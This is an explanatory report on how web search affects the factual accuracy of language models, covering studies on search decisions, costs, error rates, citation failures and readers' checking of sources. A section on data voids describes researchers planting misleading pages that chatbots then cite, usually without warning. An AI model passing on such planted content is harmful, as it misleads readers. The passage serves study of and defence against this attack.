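*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this decision in five commercial products with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about facts from news articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, which was after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. One of these questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were general questions, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "not enough information".

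Each product received two scores between −1 and 1, one averaged over news questions and the other over general questions. On news questions, a model gained a point for searching and then answering correctly, and lost one for not searching, unless it gave the right answer for a sound reason. On general questions, it gained a point for a correct and well-reasoned answer without a search, and lost one for searching or abstaining. The table omits Gemini 2.5 Flash because a fault in the test program recorded a search on every question.

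| Product | Searched on news questions | Searched on general questions | News score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

Most of the shortfall in the general scores comes from a language model's judgments of the stated reasons. Without those judgments, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small all score between 0.97 and 0.99.

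GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast rarely guessed after a failed search. GPT-5 mini searched and then abstained on 12% of the news questions, and searched and then answered wrongly on only 2.5%. Some of those abstentions were probably justified, because a few questions had faulty reference answers or referred to an article without naming it.

Mistral Small searched the web on 39 news questions and answered 38 of them correctly. On the 152 questions where it didn't search, it abstained on 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. It often seems to have detected that it lacked the answer without searching for it, although a general tendency to abstain could produce the same pattern.

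Whether a model searches depends partly on how the question is worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, meaning a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the 200 general questions did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a time cue and 82% of those without one. The figures were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small. Time cues can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched far more on news questions without a cue than on general questions.

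This is a problem for questions such as "Who chairs the company?", which give no hint that the answer may have changed. Elbadry and colleagues found that outdated facts don't produce the usual signs of doubt, so the model's own uncertainty wouldn't prompt a search either.

The study has other limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each answered every question only once per condition. Most products received an instruction to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini did not. That instruction alone can't explain why Mistral Small searched so little, because Grok 4 Fast received it too. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are doubtful because the researchers never verified its search indicator and the test program may have cut off its answers.

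### What searching costs

Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, so the search fee is one to three cents. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after the first 5,000 each month, and bills every query separately when a model runs several for one question. Developers also pay for the retrieved text as input tokens, and on Anthropic's system they pay for it again in later turns of the conversation.

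Checking every claim in a long answer is much more expensive. At Anthropic's typical rate of one to three searches per claim, an answer with fifty claims would need 50 to 150 searches, or $0.50 to $1.50 in fees before any tokens. Fifty searches would use about 300,000 input tokens if each used as many as the Shannon example. OpenAI limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens, so a model would have to check the claims in batches. Long research requests can also take several minutes, so OpenAI advises developers to run them in the background.

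In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens models used per correct response, with and without search. They counted each generated token as one, each input token as a quarter and each search as 500. Across nine models, search doubled the total per correct response, from 382 to 765. Half of the 1,188 questions had no answer, and the correct response to those was to abstain. Search rarely helps with such questions, so the increase may be smaller in ordinary use.

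When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini run more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while the cost kept rising. With search available, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response but increased accuracy on these questions only from 74.1% to 74.6%. The version of o4-mini built for long research reports was the most accurate on these questions, but it cost about 38 times as much as o4-mini with ordinary search.

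Poor sources also make answers more expensive, because models keep searching when they find nothing useful. When models searched a noisy collection of web text instead of current Wikipedia, each correct response cost 3.6 times as much on average, although accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point.

Developers can limit the number of searches or reduce the amount of text that each one adds. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a version of the company's search tool in which Claude writes a short program to remove irrelevant material before the results enter its input. On two tests of difficult web research, this raised the scores of two Claude models by 11 points on average and cut input tokens by 24%. Total token costs fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for the larger Opus 4.6, because the model also has to write the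 program.

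## How far web search lowers error rates

Web search removes most wrong answers to short factual questions, but far fewer of the unsupported claims in detailed answers on specialist subjects. The best evidence comes from running the same model on the same questions with and without search.

### Biographies and general topics

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the error rates of five models with and without web search. The prompts were FActScore's requests for biographies and LongFact's questions about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people or places. OpenAI's o3 model used a browser to mark each claim true, false or unsure. The table gives the error rate as a share of claims, first without search and then with it.

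| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

On biographies, search cut every model's error rate by more than 70%. The weakest model, o4-mini, improved most. OpenAI found errors in more than a third of its claims without search and in about one in twenty with search. Biographies consist largely of dates, places and job titles, which models easily get wrong from memory and web pages usually state outright.

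On broad concepts, the GPT-5 models got only about 1% of claims wrong without search, so there was little for search to correct. o4-mini did slightly worse with search than without it, but the difference is probably just variation between runs. Its error rate without search was 2.3% in this comparison and 3.0% on the same kind of prompt in a separate run reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

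The choice of model mattered more than search in these tests. GPT-5-thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three sets of prompts. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models both to browse well and to make fewer errors when relying on memory. But the card reports error rates without the number of claims per answer, so part of GPT-5-thinking's lead could come from leaving out uncertain claims.

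The grader also checked claims on the web, so it could have accepted a mistake that a model copied from a popular page. That would make the rates with search look somewhat better than they are.

### Single facts

Search has a larger effect on SimpleQA's short questions. Without it, GPT-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) reports that the model can reach 95.1% accuracy with search, but gives no source for the figure. At that accuracy, its error rate would be at most 4.9%. About 3% of the test's questions or reference answers are faulty, so a model with search has almost no room to improve. Older models gained just as much. GPT-4o scored 44% without search, and a version of it built for search scored 90%.

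*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests from Google that scores memory and search separately. In the memory part, models answer 2,104 questions without tools. The questions reflect what many people look up, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts in sequence, and every model uses the same search engine, Brave. The shares of wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

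| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 70% | 67% | 12% |

Models differ much less on the search part than on the memory part. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both answered only 16% of the memory questions correctly, but GPT-5 mini abstained on most of the others while Grok 4 Fast usually guessed. On the search part, their results were nearly the same. Search seems mainly to replace wrong answers with right ones in models that guess, and to supply missing answers in models that abstain.

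The two parts use different questions, so the gap between their scores isn't the effect of search alone. Google also selected both sets for difficulty. It kept a memory question only if five openly available models had all answered it incorrectly, and it removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. That model had therefore answered none of the remaining search questions correctly from memory, and it answered 60% of them correctly with search. This is a rough comparison for one model, and it slightly overstates the benefit of search, because the model would probably have got a few right by luck on a second attempt without search.

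Google created about half of the search questions by replacing a name in a simple question with a description. For example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" could become a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. When Cheng and colleagues tested the Gemini models available at the time on questions of this type, accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it. Search is of limited use if a model can't work out which fact to look up first. Current models are much better at this, and in these tests they typically ran three to five searches per question.

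### Detailed answers with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models with search were already scoring close to the maximum on tests such as SimpleQA. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and the model has to say whether a witness may testify that the mechanic spoke, the night before the assault, of plans to visit his mother a thousand miles away. One coding question asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that perform a particular networking task.

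After each of the model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims where they appear.

An automatic judge then checks the answers on law, research and medicine, in these steps:

1. Extract individual claims that have a citation attached.
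2. Search for the cited source and other evidence, for up to five rounds, until there is enough to decide.
3. Open the most promising sources in full, including PDFs, and select the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. Decide whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

If the judge can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can run its own web searches. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check in the last step, so HalluHard measures unsupported claims. A citation with the wrong year fails, and so does a claim that its source only partly supports. The judge does not count statements of uncertainty as hallucinations.

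In coding answers, where citations are rare, the judge checks for software packages, functions or settings that don't exist. An answer with even one such error counts as a hallucination. The coding rate is therefore a share of answers, while the other three rates are shares of claims. HalluHard's overall figure is a simple average of all four.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and on 92.5% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of support decisions, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE, the checker used with LongFact. SAFE uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns, which often don't include the relevant passage of a paper. With so few claims, the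 judge's six-point advantage on support decisions could partly be chance, and the test didn't cover law or medicine. The judge is accurate enough to detect the large effects of search below, but not to rank models that are a few points apart.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each from law, research and medicine and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 coding questions. They tested search on only two models, with these results:

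| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by 29%. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine, where both models had done worst without search. Both rates were still far above the roughly 1% that GPT-5-thinking reached with search on LongFact and FActScore. Those tests did not measure whether a particular source supported each claim, and they covered subjects that are much better documented on the web.

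The error rate rose slightly with search in two cases, GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Opus 4.5 on coding. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that search did harm. Reasoning effort made a bigger difference for GPT-5.2-thinking on law. Without search, its error rate was 33.5% at the default medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. More reasoning did not always help, since the rate was also lower at low effort (28.8%) than at medium, and changing the effort made almost no difference to Opus 4.5.

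### Real references, unsupported claims

Web search reduces faulty references proportionally more than it reduces claims that the cited source doesn't support. Faulty references include invented papers and real ones cited with wrong details. On research questions, search cut their rate from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

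Fan and colleagues give the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" as an example of an unsupported claim. The citation is correct, but according to the cited paper, the answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss the error.

Part of the problem is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They could confirm a paper's title and authors but couldn't read the passage they were describing. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, and Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often. Encyclopedia articles are easier to summarize accurately, so Opus 4.5's lower error rate may reflect its choice of sources as well as more careful reading. A researcher may still need the original paper, however.

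### Follow-up questions and obscure facts

Rates of unsupported claims generally rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. As evidence, they looked at conversations about research papers in which the models answered without web search, and counted how many faulty references from the first answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%. GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 12.5% and Opus 4.5 about 4%.

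Repeated references can explain only part of the rise, since most faulty references weren't repeated. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, for example, the model writing the questions was instructed to make them specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. In coding, the rate fell. Conversations tended to move from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities to invent code.

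In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure real items and invented ones. They asked, for example, for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents an artwork they had made up. Other questions covered little-cited papers and invented titles. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the obscure ones, probably because obscure works, unlike invented ones, leave enough trace in the training text to prompt a guess. Reasoning seemed to help in at least one case, since GPT-5.2-thinking abstained much more than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure items.

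Search can help most with such facts. A model that has only partly learned the details of a painting is likely to guess its dimensions, but one gallery page could provide them.

### Why detailed claims gain less

A single sentence on some web page can usually answer a question about one obscure fact. Search engines are good at finding that sentence, and the model only has to copy it. But a detailed claim about a court ruling or an experiment may depend on a passage deep in a long document, which a search engine's short extract leaves out. Function names and paper titles appear on many pages, while exactly what the function does or what the paper found may appear only in the full text. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is why unsupported content is so much more common than faulty references, with or without search.

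A detailed claim can also go wrong in more places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that search lowers the chance of getting any one detail wrong from 40% to 10%. For a claim with a single detail, the failure rate falls by three quarters. A claim with five details passes HalluHard's judge only if all five are right. If errors in the details are independent, the chance that the claim fails is

1 − (1 − *e*)⁵

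where *e* is the chance of an error in one detail. It falls from 92% to 41%, a reduction of only a little more than half. The model has improved just as much on each detail, but the strict standard makes the remaining errors count for more.

Fan and colleagues expect unsupported details to become less common as models spend more computing time on checking and get better tools for reading whole documents. They consider niche facts the harder problem because new ones keep appearing. They recommend that models recognize when they are unsure of such a fact and check it on the web.

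## Errors that remain or arise when a model searches

A model that searches depends on what the search engine returns. The results may leave out the right page or include false ones, a few of them written to mislead. Even when the model finds the right page, it may answer from what it learned in training instead. It may also cite a page that doesn't exist.

### Missing pages and near misses

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots with search get same-day news wrong, and why. For two weeks in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's articles in six BBC services: English for the US and Canada, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. One question was about which city was hosting a round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six chatbots with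 web search answered all 2,100 questions.

The chatbots answered 88% of the questions correctly on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of them could not have scored this well from memory. On the US and Canada questions, accuracy was 51–61% without search and 89–97% with it. However, the scores were inflated because each question came with five possible answers. In a one-day check without the options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

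Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The last column of this table shows the count for each cause as a share of all 12,600 answers.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search found no relevant page, or too little information | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Search found a relevant page with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Model gave its answer in an unusable format | 9.2% | 1.1% |
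| Model overrode what it had found | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Model misread the right page | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Model confused dates or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 3.3% | 0.4% |

Failed searches and near misses together caused 71.5% of the errors. The exact split is uncertain because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the cases. Unsupported claims were common in HalluHard, but misreading was rare here, probably because a news article usually states the requested detail in a single sentence.

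In one near miss, a model was asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model relied on English-language shipping pages that gave 10–12%. Such an answer counts as wrong although it matches the page the model read, and it may be true for another year or under another definition. A reader who checked the citation would find the number there and have no reason to doubt it.

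All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap has other causes. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories, which are harder to find in any language, and the researchers ran every search from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages. The problem extends beyond Hindi. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models there draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

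Suzgun and colleagues recommend indexing Hindi pages better and ranking local-language sources higher, but they tested neither change. Access also matters, and the BBC blocks many AI companies from collecting its pages. Other outlets often report the same facts, which reduces the harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90% of the questions correctly without ever citing the BBC.

Xie and colleagues found that searching again helps only up to a point. Trying another product may also help. The multilingual test *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) gave difficult browsing questions to five models with built-in search. For 179 of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, and for 49 of those, only one did. Someone who consulted all five would often get the right answer, but would still have to work out which answer was right. If no search succeeds, the model can abstain instead of guessing.

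### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test the effect, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news. One altered question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53%, but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The answer options included "insufficient information to answer".

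Four models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions did far worse on these. Grok 4 got 70% right, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, close to the 17% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases.

Noticing a false premise didn't guarantee a correct answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged or corrected 78% of the false premises in its reasoning but often still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 did so for only 59% but had the best score, because its searches often found the correct information anyway. In ordinary use, Claude's behavior might be more helpful than its score suggests, since a reader who sees the warning at least knows that something is wrong with the question.

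Searching can make this kind of error worse, because a query that repeats the user's mistake will tend to return pages that seem to fit it. The obvious remedy is to have the model check the premise before it looks for the answer, but the experiment did not measure how much that would help. The questions were also designed to mislead, so the scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary slips cause false answers.

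### When memory and a page disagree

Suppose a model remembers one answer and finds a different one on a web page. Let *a* be the probability that its memory is right on questions of this kind, and *b* the probability that the page is right. If errors in the two are independent and exactly one of them is right this time, the odds in favor of memory are

*a*(1 − *b*) to *b*(1 − *a*)

When a model's memory and a web page disagree, the model should trust whichever is more reliable. For the boiling point of a common chemical, memory might be right 95% of the time and an anonymous blog 80% of the time, so the odds favor memory by almost five to one. For the head of a company, memory might be right only 50% of the time because someone new may have taken the post, and the odds then favor the same blog by four to one.

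The hard part is estimating *a* and *b*. A model is no less confident about outdated facts, so it will tend to overestimate *a* when it should use the page instead. Estimating *b* requires judging the source.

Early models deferred too readily to the documents they were given. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave models, including GPT-4o, documents in which they had changed the answer. When a model's own answer was correct, it adopted the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the altered value was far from the truth or when the model had been more confident in its original answer.

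Models also make errors by overriding a page they have retrieved. In the BBC test, this caused 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6–10% for the other models. These errors made up little more than 1% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, and it ranked third in overall accuracy, so overriding pages may have helped as often as it hurt. Some of the answers scored as errors were not false. One article rounded the length of the border between India and Bangladesh to 2,500 miles, and the scoring penalized models that chose the more exact 4,096 kilometers.

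Search can also replace a decent estimate with a worse one. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the true values from survey data, and most of these exact figures don't appear in any publication. Four models then answered a sample of the questions again with up to five web searches each.

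Search made two of the four models significantly worse. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but with only 32 questions, that could have been chance. Across all four models, the answer with search was better in 40% of comparisons.

Hobor and colleagues conclude that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and modestly helps weaker ones. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. In the main experiment without search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error was 80% of the true value, slightly worse than GPT-5.2's 71%. A simpler explanation is that the models found published figures for a different group, year or definition and relied on them too heavily, which would make these errors near misses again. The experiment shows that search can do harm on questions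 of this kind, but with only 25 questions from each of four datasets, it can't show how often.

Wu, Wu and Zou also tested a way to choose between a model's own answer and a document's answer when the two conflict. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of each answer, and choosing on this basis improved accuracy. A model could also report both answers and say where each comes from, which would prevent it from stating the wrong one as settled fact but would leave the reader to choose.

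### Invented web addresses

A model with search can still cite a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. If an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented. If it had one, they counted the address as a real page that had since disappeared.

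Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Together, they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. But the two agents' rates differed so much that the combined figure is not representative of either.

| System | Addresses checked | Invented | Real but now dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
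| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' web addresses, so their average mostly reflects its results. It invented addresses far more often than Google's ordinary search model, but OpenAI's agent did so less often than GPT-4o with search. Running more searches therefore doesn't by itself lead a model to invent more addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this. Some of the rates may be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

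Citing more sources did not indicate better quality either. In a second test, with 2,177 questions from 32 academic and professional fields, GPT-5.1 cited an average of 46 URLs per question, of which 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11, of which 4.2% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on healthcare, where 17.4% of its URLs were dead.

Dead links have the best remedy of any error in this section. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether an address works and let them correct their citations before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept generating addresses the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

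Those rates leave out the 10–20% of addresses that the program couldn't classify, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. If the rest were dead, they would add one or two percentage points to the totals. The program also can't check whether a working page supports the claim, and pages that don't are the more common problem in HalluHard.

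### False and planted pages

Searches on a popular subject usually return several pages, so the model is likely to see reliable pages alongside a false one. Some subjects, such as a new dietary supplement, have almost no reliable coverage. Researchers call these gaps data voids. When a model searches for such a subject, it may find only a single misleading page.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted pages on such subjects would appear in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. With one planted page per subject, the page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page carried a warning, so about 22% of all answers passed on its content without one.

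The researchers deliberately chose subjects with little coverage, so their result doesn't show that planted pages affect a third of ordinary answers. But people may be especially likely to ask a chatbot about such subjects, since they can find little elsewhere. Asking in a skeptical tone helped only slightly, and no model was clearly safer than the others. The study was large enough to rule out that changing the tone or the model would halve the odds of a planted page affecting the answer, but not to rule out a smaller benefit.

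One remedy is to restrict the model to sources that people have vetted. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, calls a curated database of evidence the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking. Such a database is expensive to build because it has to cover many subjects, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence. It would probably contain nothing about a brand-new supplement, but that could still be an improvement if the model then declined to answer. A model that searches the open web could warn the reader whenever its answer rests on one unfamiliar page, which the three products in the experiment seldom did.

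### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest human review of AI answers about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without knowing which assistant had written each one. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the assistants the same 30 questions, such as why Justin Trudeau had resigned, and asked them to use its reporting where possible. All four assistants could search the web, but they ran on their default settings, so some answers may have come from memory.

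The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes this as misrepresenting the news 45% of the time. The figure also includes answers that had no sources, lacked context or presented opinion as fact, so it is not a rate of factual errors. The last column of this table shows the share of answers with inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader, based on the report's counts.

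| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest answers with serious factual errors. Its main fault was missing or wrong sources. Across all four assistants, 17% of answers contained a serious factual error, or 20% if misquotations are counted.

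The rate of significant problems varied widely by subject. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found such problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters had added.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this study. The models have changed since then, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their content. The study included no answers with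 search turned off, so it can't show whether search made the assistants better or worse.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a recurring test. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the charity had previously found chatbots making dozens of major errors about false claims. In an earlier case, Full Fact found that Grok had identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

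The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026. Every day for ten weeks, staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and political balance. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

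Repeating the questions daily shows that a chatbot can be right one day and wrong the next, which a single round would miss. The report's introduction gives no error rates for these findings and doesn't say whether the chatbots could search. The outdated answers might have come from memory, in which case search would help, or from old web pages, in which case the model would need to check a page's date.

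### Whether sources help readers catch errors

Citations could limit the harm from all these errors if readers used them to check answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested a version of this idea in an online experiment with 560 Americans. Each participant read nine questions with answers from a language model. Three answers were true, three contained a minor falsehood and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a Google search themselves. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with these average results:

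| Group | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Google results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Ran their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more skeptical of false answers without making them doubt true ones. When the results appeared beside the answer, the gap between people's ratings of true answers and minor falsehoods roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62 points. Running a search themselves also made people more confident in true answers. About 91% of the results included a correct answer, but both groups with search results still rated minor falsehoods well above the middle of the scale.

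The benefit is probably smaller in everyday use. The experiment asked people to judge accuracy and showed them independent search results. A chatbot selects the pages it cites, so in a near miss they will support the wrong answer. Readers also have to open those pages, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

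Readers also cannot judge an answer's accuracy by whether it has citations. In the BBC test, GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and got 85% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 85% and got 94% right.

Companies may have little incentive to make checking easier. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people who saw search results or ran their own search rated the language model lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55, apparently because they noticed more of its mistakes.

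## How a longer context window helps, and how errors return as it fills

A model with the right document in its input can copy a fact instead of recalling it, and a longer context window leaves room for more documents. But models become less reliable at finding and using a fact as the text around it grows.

### Reading instead of remembering

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single document helps in *Lost in the Middle*. They had several models answer 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, first from memory and then with the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 88.3%. The accuracy of MPT-30B, an open model, rose from 31.5% to 81.9%, which narrowed the gap between the two from 25 percentage points to 6.

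The benefit should be larger still for a private contract or an obscure manual, which the model probably never saw in training. Retrieval systems usually cut documents into pieces and supply only those that seem relevant, but the meaning of one piece can depend on another. Suppose clause 14 of a contract limits the supplier's liability, clause 2 defines "supplier", and an appendix exempts certain losses from the limit. A model that receives only clause 14 can quote it accurately and still give the wrong answer. Putting the whole contract in the input also gives the model the definition and the exemption.

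Some questions have no single relevant passage. To say how many of a company's leases expire next year, a model needs every lease.

### From a few thousand tokens to a million

Many early language models had context windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 had windows ranging from about 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million, or roughly 750,000 English words, in early 2024. Lengthening the window was difficult for several reasons, all of which come from how a model relates the words of a text to each other.

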